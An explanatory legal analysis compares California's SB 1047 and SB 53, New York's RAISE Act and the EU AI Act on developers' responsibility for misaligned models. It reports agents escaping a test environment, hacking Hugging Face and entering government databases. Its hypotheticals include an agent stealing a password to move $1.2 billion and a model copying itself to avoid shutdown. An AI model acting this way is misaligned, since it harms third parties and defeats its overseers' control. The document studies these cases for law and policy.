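# Frontier AI laws and developers' responsibility for model failures

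## The dispute over blame and the four laws that test it

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. They are narrower than most AI regulation, which deals with matters like biased hiring software or deepfakes. They address very large-scale harm, whether from a person who uses a model to build a weapon or from a model that does something nobody asked it to do. California's legislature passed such a bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. California and New York have since enacted frontier AI laws, and the European Union has put comparable duties into its AI Act.

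These laws deal with harm that starts with the model, so they bear on an argument about blame. AI researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. The developer is the company that trains the model, not the people who use it or the businesses that build products on it. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that one of its AI agents had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI used the term misalignment, others referred to "rogue" agents, and several critics objected to such language.

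### What the two sides hold

Critics complain that such words present a company's decisions as the acts of a machine. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that AI cannot think for itself or take independent action, so an agent cannot go rogue. The essay cites incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which agents that had failed at their assigned tasks got into outside databases, including Australian and US government ones. Higgins writes that OpenAI had not predicted this but does not seem to have restricted it either. On that reading, the company left such access possible, and the word "rogue" excuses it from responsibility. The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026) similarly argues that agents act within parameters that people set, and that those people have to set them correctly.

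Higgins infers the lack of restrictions from a public statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a review of the agents' internet access. The inference fits the database incidents better than the Hugging Face one, where OpenAI meant to seal the agent in. But the point about blame does not depend on this inference, because even if a barrier failed, somebody designed it and decided it was good enough.

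Defenders of the term can accept all of this and still use it. In their view, calling a model misaligned means that a company built something it could not adequately control and used or released it anyway, just as an engineer who reports that a bridge cable snapped is not blaming the cable. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) comes close to this position by treating the incident reports of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic as admissions about the companies. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made the point more sharply when he sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI "developed, trained and evaluated dangerous models that fail to follow instructions", which makes the models' misbehaviour part of the charge against the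 company. OpenAI's spokesperson also spoke of "misaligned model activity", but described the company's efforts to address it and added that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge.

So both sides agree that the company should answer for what its model does. They disagree about whether talk of misalignment makes that harder, and the lawsuit shows that the same terms can be used both to accuse a company and to defend it. Laws offer a way to examine the question without relying on those terms, because their drafters had to decide who owes what to whom when a model evades control or does something that would be a crime if a human did it.

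### Some legal terms

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed; until it becomes law, it is a bill. The EU AI Act is a regulation, the EU's nearest equivalent to a statute, and it binds companies directly in every member state. A duty is something the law requires a person or company to do or not do. Some duties, such as filing a report within 15 days, are easy to check. Others depend on a standard of care, which sets how careful someone has to be. The usual standard is reasonable care, meaning what a careful person or company would do in the circumstances. That standard is much older than AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of an early version of SB 1047 that the state's Civil Code already deals with injuries that people cause through "want of ordinary care".

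A developer meets a standard of reasonable care if it tested its model as thoroughly as a careful company would, even if the model still hurts somebody. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Commentary on frontier AI laws sometimes confuses the two. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a useful comparison of the state laws, puts the heading "strict liability" over a clause in New York's first bill that forbade releasing a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That clause still depends on what is reasonable, and a developer could obey it and have its model cause harm anyway.

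A developer that breaks a rule may owe the state a civil penalty even if nobody was harmed. Damages go to the people who were harmed and normally depend on the size of their loss. SB 53, the California law now in force, provides only a civil penalty for breaches of its safety rules. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A hospital that lost $20 million to an AI-run cyberattack would get none of the penalty. To recover its loss, it would have to sue under another law, which SB 53 does not prevent.

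### The four laws and where they stand

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected to a threshold based on a model's cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for not considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Newsom did not object to holding developers responsible as such. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he called for "severe consequences for bad actors".

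The veto led to an expert working group and then to a narrower bill, also by Wiener, called SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States.

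New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, exists in two different versions. The legislature passed the first in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, but in a memorandum she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with legislators on a chapter amendment, a follow-up law that rewrites a bill the governor has just signed. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the final law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed the first text and replaced it with a new one, much of it in the same words as SB 53. The first version still matters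 as a record of what New York's legislators had been willing to vote for.

The EU AI Act covers far more than frontier models, but part of it sets duties for general-purpose AI models, with heavier duties for those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* Under the timetable adopted with it, the duties for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them, including through fines, from 2 August 2026.

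Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But in June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed draft legislation that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a federal statute could undo much of California's regulation.

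### Which developers the laws cover

All four laws start with a threshold for the computation used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. The American threshold is 10^26 operations, and the European threshold is 10^25. The laws differ in their other criteria for the model or the company.

| Law | Status | Training compute | Training cost | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Veto, September 2024 | More than 10^26 operations; at least 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | More than $100 million; more than $10 million for fine-tuning | No test |
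| RAISE Act, first version (New York) | Signature December 2025; repeal and replacement March 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; no separate figure for a distilled model | More than $100 million; more than $5 million for a distilled model | No test |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations, later modifications included | No test | More than $500 million for the heavier duties |
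| RAISE Act, amended (New York) | In force from January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | No test | Same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Applicable since August 2025 | Presumption above 10^25 operations | No test | No test |

The final text of State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered a model only if it met both the compute test and the cost test. The developer calculated the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. A company that did enough fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model) on someone else's covered model also counted as a developer. The first RAISE bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had a similar rule for distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The bill applied only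 to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computation for training frontier models.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) drops the cost test and classifies companies by revenue. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, or starts a training run intended to exceed that number, is a frontier developer and must publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer. It must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that hid an incident would break the law but owe no penalty under it. New York's amended *Responsible AI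 Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two tiers and also limits its main penalties to the upper one.

These choices can considerably change a developer's duties. SB 1047 and the first RAISE bill would have imposed their full set of duties on a start-up with revenue of $200 million that spends $150 million on computation to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under SB 53, the same start-up must produce the short report and the incident reports, but no framework. None of the American texts covers a company with revenue of $10 billion whose largest training run used 5 × 10^25 operations, however capable the resulting model is. In Europe, the presumption of systemic risk applies to that model.

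The second case is close to the one Newsom worried about in 2024, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, did not remove it. The law kept the compute threshold he had criticised and dropped only the cost test. In its findings, the legislature concedes that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, though the legislature would have to act on the advice. Brookings reports a related worry that companies might stay just under 10^26 operations or organise themselves to avoid the revenue threshold. It estimates that SB 53 covers roughly five to eight companies, and anything these laws establish about responsibility applies only to a handful of very large firms.

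### Why naming the developer proves little

All four laws put their duties on developers, but this does not show that lawmakers hold developers responsible for model failures, or that talk of misalignment has done no harm. A law can only impose duties on persons and organisations. The amended RAISE Act defines a "person" as an individual, a company, a partnership or some other group of people. The definition does not include AI models, which could not pay a fine or file a report. Even a legislature that blamed the model entirely would have had to impose the duties on a person or organisation.

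The law on dog bites shows the difference. It has always addressed owners, but the conditions for liability vary. Under the traditional common-law rule, an owner was generally liable for a bite only if they had reason to know that the dog was dangerous. In California, the owner generally pays even if the dog had never shown any sign of viciousness. The first rule leaves much of the loss from a dog's unexpected behaviour with the victim, while the second moves it to the person who chose to keep the dog. To learn where a legal system places responsibility, one therefore has to read the conditions and the remedies.

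Statutes also come out of bargaining, and a weak duty may reflect legislators' fear of driving companies away more than their belief about who is at fault. Early in his veto message, Newsom mentions that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The laws are therefore better evidence of what developers must answer for than of what legislators privately thought about machines.

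### Five questions that tell more

Five questions address the issue more directly. A law can be strict on one and lenient on another, so the answers may not lead to a single verdict.

1. Does behaviour that nobody prompted count as the developer's risk? A legislature that saw such behaviour as the machine's own affair could have limited the developer's duties to theft of the model and misuse by people. SB 1047 did not: among the safety incidents a developer had to report was a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

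2. Who sets the standard, the law or the developer? Under a duty of reasonable care, a court measures the company against an outside yardstick. SB 53 works differently. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe an arrangement in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. The case for it is that the companies hold much of the expertise and that rules written too early may entrench bad policy. The price is that a company with a vague framework has little to violate.

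3. Must the developer tell the state when a model fails? Much of the evidence about such failures sits on the developer's own computers. Without a duty to report, outsiders depend on what the company publishes, in words of the company's choosing, and that is exactly where the critics expect the blame to slide. California's complaint against OpenAI makes the link itself. As quoted by Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, it accuses the company of obstructing an investigation "rather than take responsibility".

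4. Does the developer pay for the harm? A company may have to file every document on time and still leave the cost of an accident with the people it hurt. A penalty of $1 million is small beside the $1 billion in damage that can make a risk "catastrophic" under SB 53. What matters here is whether victims can recover their losses, under the frontier law or under older law that it leaves standing.

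5. Is the model's autonomy an excuse? An autonomy defence is the plea that a defendant is not liable because the AI system acted on its own. If courts accepted it, the critics would be right in the most practical sense, since a way of describing machines would have become a way of escaping judgment. The list of duties in a statute does not settle the matter. Under one clause of the amended RAISE Act, for instance, a large frontier developer remains free to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm, and the clause leaves open whether the developer's own model could be such a factor.

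## How the laws describe dangerous behaviour by a model

The main duties in each of these laws depend on a defined term. SB 1047 and the first RAISE bill used "critical harm", SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use "catastrophic risk", and the EU AI Act uses "systemic risk". A developer's duties to assess and limit danger cover only what the term covers, so other laws mostly govern disasters that fall outside it. The drafters also had to describe a model doing something terrible that nobody asked for, the kind of behaviour that the argument over blame is about.

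### Critical harm, catastrophic risk and systemic risk

The table compares the definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the two New York texts, AGORA's database copy of the statute *California SB 53* (2025), and the European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the EU Act's definitions. The table leaves out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which all the American definitions cover.

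| Text | Minimum harm | Human involvement | Model behaviour that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Mass casualties or $500 million | "Limited" oversight, for crimes | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence; comparable grave harms |
| RAISE Act, first version | 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion | No meaningful intervention | Crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
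| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion, in a single incident | No meaningful oversight, for cyberattacks and crimes | Cyberattacks; murder, assault, extortion and theft; evading control |
| EU AI Act | No figure | Not part of the definition | No fixed list |

SB 1047 had the broadest of the American definitions. Its last category covered "other grave harms" to public safety and security of comparable severity, and the bill did not specify how many victims counted as "mass casualties". New York's first bill dropped this open-ended category and set a number of victims.

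Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if the possible disaster is large enough and involves a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or listed crime without supervision, or evading control. If a frontier model gave an engineer bad advice and a bridge collapsed, killing 200 people, the disaster would not qualify, because bad advice is not on the list. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same wording, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the two definitions match.

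The change from "harm" to "risk" also matters. A critical harm is an event, but a model can pose a catastrophic risk for years without hurting anybody. SB 1047 also imposed duties before any harm occurred, but it did so by forbidding an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its definition of critical harm did not depend on whether anyone could have expected it.

The EU definition, by contrast, requires a systemic risk to be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because so many people use the model or because of its effects on areas such as health, public security and fundamental rights. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other businesses build on it. A flaw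 in a model that runs inside thousands of products could pose such a risk, but a model used by one small company is very unlikely to.

*Recital 110* of the EU's AI Act gives examples of risks from models, including weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A recital is part of an EU law's preamble. It explains the law's purpose and guides interpretation, but creates no duty by itself. None of the American definitions comes as close to using the word "misalignment". The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, goes further. It requires signatories to consider loss of control as a systemic risk, and lists "misalignment with human intent" among the model tendencies that can give rise to systemic risks.

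### Measuring a model against a human offender

Crimes by AI models are difficult to cover in a statute because most serious crimes require a state of mind as well as an act. Theft, for example, generally requires an intention to deprive the owner of the property. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents and criminal law, explains that an agent traditionally cannot be responsible for a crime because it lacks legal personhood, intent, capacity or knowledge. A statute that referred simply to theft by an AI model would therefore describe a legal impossibility.

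The American texts judge a model's conduct as if a human had committed it. SB 1047 covered conduct that "would, if committed by a human, constitute a crime", and the later texts use nearly the same words. A court would ask whether a human who did what the model did would be guilty. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) makes the similar point that any AI agent's behaviour either complies with the law or breaks it, whatever the agent's legal status. The American test requires no belief that a model has a mind, so Higgins, who argues that AI cannot think for itself, could apply it without contradiction.

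The statutes do not explain how to determine the imaginary person's state of mind. An agent might send $2 billion to the wrong account because it misread the account number. A person who made the same honest mistake would not be a thief. If the agent instead forged an approval and then deleted the record, a court could infer what a person who took those steps would have intended, much as juries infer intent from conduct in ordinary trials. Cases in between would be harder, such as an agent moving money that its records wrongly showed as belonging to its user. A person who sincerely believed the money was the user's would usually have a defence.

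The range of crimes also shrank. SB 1047 and the first RAISE bill covered any crime in the state's penal law that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as well as soliciting or aiding one. SB 53 names murder, assault, extortion and theft, and adds cyberattacks, which it does not define and which need no comparison with a human. Suppose an unsupervised agent runs a chemical plant with gross carelessness and 60 workers die. For a human that could well be manslaughter, which the two earlier bills covered. SB 53 does not list manslaughter, so the deaths would count only if the agent had also done something the law does list, such as evading control.

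Legislators narrowed the condition about supervision as well. The RAISE bill as first introduced in the New York State Senate referred to a model acting with "limited human intervention", much like SB 1047. The version that passed used "no meaningful human intervention", and SB 53 has similar wording. If an employee glances at an agent's activity log once a day, the oversight is clearly limited, but a developer could still argue that it is meaningful. A company with poor supervision might then be in a better legal position than one with none.

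### The model acts and the developer owes the duty

SB 53's definition describes the model with active verbs: it provides assistance, engages in conduct or evades control. But the developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must also contribute to the risk. The definition therefore connects the developer's actions, the model's dangerous behaviour and the resulting harm to people. SB 1047 made the same connection by covering only harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model caused or materially enabled.

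The model is the subject of sentences in the statutes' definitions, but the developer is the subject in the sections on duties, and "shall" write a framework, report an incident or take reasonable care. American legislators wrote the kind of sentence the critics object to, in which a machine steals or escapes, and used it to describe a company's risk.

The laws could instead have imposed legal duties on AI agents themselves. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a proposal to do this without giving agents the rights of legal persons. Under that scheme, "the agent broke the law" would describe a breach by the agent, whereas under SB 53 it describes one step in a sequence that begins with the developer. So a developer does not fall outside SB 53's definition merely by showing that the model, and no employee, took the decisive step, though this does not settle who pays for any harm.

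The first RAISE bill defined artificial intelligence as a system that works towards "human-defined objectives". If a model had pursued an aim that no human gave it, its developer could have argued that the definition did not cover it. The argument would probably have failed, since people do set objectives for such a model, even if it then pursues others. But SB 1047, SB 53 and the EU Act avoid this problem by referring to "explicit or implicit objectives", and New York adopted those words in its amendment.

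### Evading the control of the developer or user

SB 53 treats evasion of control as a separate kind of dangerous behaviour. A model can evade control without committing a crime, and even while engineers are watching it closely. SB 1047's definition of critical harm had no such category. The first RAISE bill mentioned evasion only as something a developer's testing procedure had to examine.

This part of the American definition fits misalignment best because it concerns the relation between the model and the people who are supposed to direct it. It also covers harm that no criminal statute describes. Suppose a model copies itself onto a cloud provider's servers to avoid being shut down, and the extra load brings down hospital systems in three states. Lawyers might disagree about which crime a human would have committed by doing the same, but the model has clearly evaded human control.

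The control that the model evades must be that of the "developer or user". A user might order an agent to switch off the developer's monitoring, and the agent would then be obeying the user while evading the developer. Read literally, the "or" means that evading either one's control is enough, so the developer could not defend itself by saying that the model did exactly what its user wanted.

The European code's definition of loss of control covers the risks that arise when people can no longer count on being able to steer a model, change it or switch it off. The definition does not require proof that the model evaded anything, so a model whose stop command simply fails would fit. The code also makes a comparison similar to the American one with a human offender. It lists "lawlessness" among the tendencies that can create systemic risk, and this includes acting without reasonable regard to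 the legal duties of a person in a similar position. Those duties include civil ones, such as keeping personal data private, as well as duties under criminal law.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that both SB 53 and the European code require developers to deal with loss of control. However, SB 53 counts only deaths, injuries and property losses from "a single incident", while the European definition has no such limit. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe scenarios that range from a model quickly copying itself out of its developer's systems to a gradual loss of human power. A transfer of decisions to machines over ten years, for example, would not involve the single incident that SB 53 requires.

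### Causation and the exclusions

A developer's activities need not be the only or main cause of the harm. SB 53 requires only that they "materially contribute" to it, and SB 1047 and the first RAISE bill required only that they "materially enabled" it. None of the texts defines "materially". In ordinary legal use, it means a contribution large enough to matter, which excludes a model that only corrected the spelling in a criminal's plan.

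Both California texts exclude harm from information that people could have found elsewhere. The exclusion mainly concerns weapons. If a model repeats what is already in a chemistry textbook, the developer is not responsible under either text for the result. SB 1047 applied the exclusion to information that an ordinary person could reasonably get without a covered model. SB 53 applies it to information that is public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot defend itself by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The exclusion does little for a developer whose agent has committed a crime, because even if the agent used a hacking technique that anyone can read about, the harm came from what it did with the technique.

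Under SB 53, the exclusion for combinations with other software applies only if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm", so it is less useful to developers than it looks. An agent always combines a model with other software, such as a browser or a payment tool, and a developer might want to blame the tool. But a model that chose the target of a theft and planned it did contribute to the harm, whoever wrote the payment tool.

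The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists late changes, made in the September 2025 amendments, that the bill's supporters accepted to meet opponents' concerns. The amendments folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of catastrophic risk and added exclusions for lawful federal activity and for lost equity value. Under the equity exclusion, a fall in a company's share price does not count towards the billion-dollar threshold. New York's amended Act has the same rule.

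The first RAISE bill went furthest on causation. It covered harm by an "intervening human actor", someone who comes between the developer and the victim, such as a criminal who uses the model to rob people. In the version the New York State Senate passed, such harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it; the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities; and a different design, better security or a safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The bill as introduced was tougher on developers, because it required only that they had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely".

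No equivalent rule existed for a model that acted alone. If a criminal ordered an agent to rob a bank, the state would have had to establish all three conditions. If the agent robbed the bank unasked, the developer could not invoke the rule because no human had intervened. It was therefore easier to connect the harm to the developer when the model acted autonomously. The 2026 amendment removed the rule but kept the clause that lets a developer argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible.

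### Whether unexpected behaviour is foreseeable

The most important limit in SB 53 is that a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material". The phrase appears in the California State Assembly's *SB 53*, an analysis of an earlier draft, so it was not a last-minute concession. The limit could matter a great deal for emergent behaviour, meaning abilities or habits that appear in a trained model though nobody designed them.

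A developer could argue that training produces behaviour that even the people who run it cannot predict. On this argument, if no careful company could have expected what a model did, the risk was not foreseeable. It was therefore not a catastrophic risk, and the developer had no duty to plan for it in a framework. California's legislature passed SB 1047 a year before SB 53, and the earlier bill's definition of critical harm did not mention foreseeability. Courts usually assume that a legislature adds a word for a reason. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature also wrote that developers should take due care in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks".

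The opposing reading relies on the list of behaviours, in which the legislature named evading control as one way a foreseeable risk can arise. If evasion were unforeseeable by nature, that part of the definition would cover nothing. The findings also identify "malfunctions" and loss of control as known concerns, and developers must describe how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight. Every large developer has therefore had notice of this kind of behaviour since the statute passed. In negligence law, a defendant generally has to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it comes about. On that approach, a developer could not defend itself by saying that nobody guessed which password an agent would steal.

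The word "foreseeable" also covers what a company should have foreseen, so a company that skipped the tests a careful company would have run cannot rely on its ignorance. Each publicised incident makes the next one easier to foresee, so a defence that was plausible in early 2025 would be weaker after the Hugging Face breach.

The second reading fits the text better, because the first makes a whole category nearly useless. Even under that reading, the foreseeable risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a loss above a billion dollars, in a single incident. A developer might therefore concede that its agents sometimes break rules but deny that anyone could have expected one of them to do so much damage. A court's view of that argument may depend on what access the developer gave the agent. It is easier to foresee a billion-dollar theft by an agent connected to a bank's payment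 system than by one that can only edit documents.

The EU definition covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects, so once a model has caused harm, a developer cannot exclude that harm from the definition by saying nobody foresaw it. The developer could still dispute other elements of the definition, such as whether the risk can spread at scale.

### An invented bank theft under each definition

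Suppose a developer that exceeds every threshold offers a model in the United States and Europe. A freight company uses an agent built on the model to pay its suppliers. When the company's account runs low, the agent finds a bank employee's password in an email, poses as the employee and transfers $1.2 billion to accounts abroad. Nobody has told it to raise money, and no person is supervising it. The bank never recovers the money, but nobody is physically hurt.

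This would have been a critical harm under SB 1047 because the agent acted with limited oversight, the loss was above $500 million, and a human who did the same would have committed theft. The category for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure would be harder to apply because the bank stayed open and the payment system kept working, but the state would not need to rely on it. This would also have been a critical harm under the first RAISE bill. The loss meets the bill's $1 billion threshold, and the freight company is not an intervening human actor because it inflicted no harm on the bank.

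Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the theft is large enough and took place in a single incident without meaningful oversight. Using a stolen password to enter the bank's system may well be a cyberattack too. If the agent also bypassed the freight company's spending limit, it evaded its user's control. It is still unclear whether the danger was foreseeable and material before that night. The developer would say that no test had shown anything similar. The state would look for earlier cases of the model using passwords it was not supposed to have.

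In Europe, a theft by a model would point to a systemic risk only if the same tendency could appear wherever businesses use the model, with significant effects on the EU market. A large sum stolen once would not be enough. The case for systemic risk would be strong if thousands of companies had connected agents based on the model to their bank accounts. The code's loss-of-control category would also be relevant if the developer could not reliably stop the behaviour.

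If the loss were $400 million and everything else stayed the same, the theft would fall below the thresholds in SB 1047 and the first RAISE bill. California could have tried to use SB 1047's category for other grave harms of comparable severity, but a court would probably have been reluctant to apply it to an ordinary theft below $500 million. SB 1047 did not exclude lost equity value, so the state might also have tried to count the fall in the bank's share price. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act rule that out, and under them the $400 million theft would no longer count as a catastrophe that has occurred.

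A theft of $400 million can still be evidence of a catastrophic risk. If the agent took that amount because it was all the account held, the same behaviour could cause a loss of more than $1 billion from a larger account, and the developer would struggle to argue after the first theft that the larger loss was unforeseeable. The smaller loss would hardly change the European analysis, because the Act sets no minimum loss, although it would be weaker evidence of a significant impact on the market.

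## The duty of reasonable care in SB 1047 and the first RAISE bill

SB 1047 went much further than SB 53, the law California eventually passed. It set out what a developer had to do before training a model, before releasing it and every year after that, and it judged much of this by a standard of reasonable care. New York's first RAISE bill required fewer steps but also forbade dangerous releases. Neither set of rules is law today, though several 2026 proposals would bring back binding limits.

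### What SB 1047 required, step by step

Under the California Legislature's final text of SB 1047, a company about to spend, for example, $200 million at market prices on the computation for a new model would first have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers. The company would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, stopping the training, the model itself and every copy or modified version that the company controlled. Before doing so, it would have had to consider whether a sudden stop might disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid whose operator relied on the model.

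Before training began, the company also needed a written safety and security protocol. It had to describe the safeguards, the testing procedure and the conditions for a full shutdown in enough detail that an outsider could readily check whether the company was following it. The testing procedure had to account for changes people might make to the model after training. The company had to put senior staff in charge of compliance. It also had to publish the protocol, though it could redact trade secrets and similar material, and the Attorney General could ask for the full version.

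After training, the company had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records that would let a third party repeat its tests. It then had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace harmful actions back to the model. Traceability would have mattered in any dispute about blame, because it is hard to hold a developer responsible for an agent's action if nobody can establish that the agent took it.

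Even then, the company could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The company also could not use such a model itself, except for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. The ban therefore applied if its staff used such a model to write software before release. It might not have applied to a case like the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test. OpenAI could have argued that it was only evaluating the model, and California would have had to respond that a test the agent could escape was not a reasonable evaluation. But developers also had a separate duty to take reasonable care that their models did not pose unreasonable risks of critical harm. That duty applied from before training and had no exception for tests.

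From 2026 the company also had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the findings, again with redactions. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a yearly statement assessing, among other things, the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent critical harm even if the company complied with it. Employees could warn the Attorney General about an unreasonable risk even if their employer had broken no law.

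### How careful a developer had to be

The bill gave courts four factors for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks. None of these was conclusive, so a company could not escape liability just by showing that its rivals were equally careless. American courts had already taken a similar view. In a well-known 1932 case, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios, although most of their competitors did the same.

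*SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an explanatory document that defends the bill, argues that a developer whose carelessness led to a foreseeable disaster would owe damages under ordinary negligence law even without SB 1047. The bill mainly added duties that applied before any disaster and let a public official enforce them.

The ban on release applied if "there is an unreasonable risk", whatever the developer knew, and did not mention care. If a company had tested its model thoroughly but missed a dangerous ability that no existing test could have detected, it would have met its duty of care, but the state could still have argued that the release was unlawful. The summary supports the company's side, because it defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, and a reasonable person can only judge a risk from the available evidence.

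### From a "positive safety determination" to reasonable care

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes an earlier version of the bill, from March 2024, in which a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This required it to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, with a margin for safety. A developer that certified the determination under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. A developer that could not make the determination had to adopt safeguards much like those in the final bill and refrain from training the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

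A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22". It argued that developers had to train a model to find out whether it was safe, but could not train it until they knew. The committee replied that the coalition had misread the bill. A developer only had to determine whether it could vouch for the model. If it could not, as the committee expected in most cases, it could adopt the safeguards and start training.

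In June 2024, after the Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, an Assembly committee removed the exemption, which had been renamed and now required "reasonable assurance" that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) objected that developers had to judge a model that did not yet exist, and that exemptions made little sense in a bill that treated all very large models as inherently risky. The committee also changed a duty to "refrain" from dangerous releases into a clear ban, because it concluded from a dictionary definition that "refrain" arguably required a developer only to try its best.

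Another amendment directly affected autonomous models. The bill had covered only harms that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The committee noticed that this might exclude a case in which a robot stabbed many people, since the robot's maker could just as easily have stabbed them without it. The committee therefore narrowed the exclusion to harms that came from publicly accessible information.

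Legislators made the last major changes in August. They removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. They also changed "reasonable assurance" in the June version to "reasonable care". The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amended text by 30 to 9.

| Version | Exemption | Standard for the protocol | Outside audit | Statements to the state |
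|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Positive safety determination | Adequate to prevent critical harm | As appropriate | Under penalty of perjury |
| June 2024 | None | Reasonable assurance | Certificate before use or release, from 2028 | Under penalty of perjury |
| Final text, August 2024 | None | Reasonable care | Yearly, from 2026 | Signature of a senior officer |

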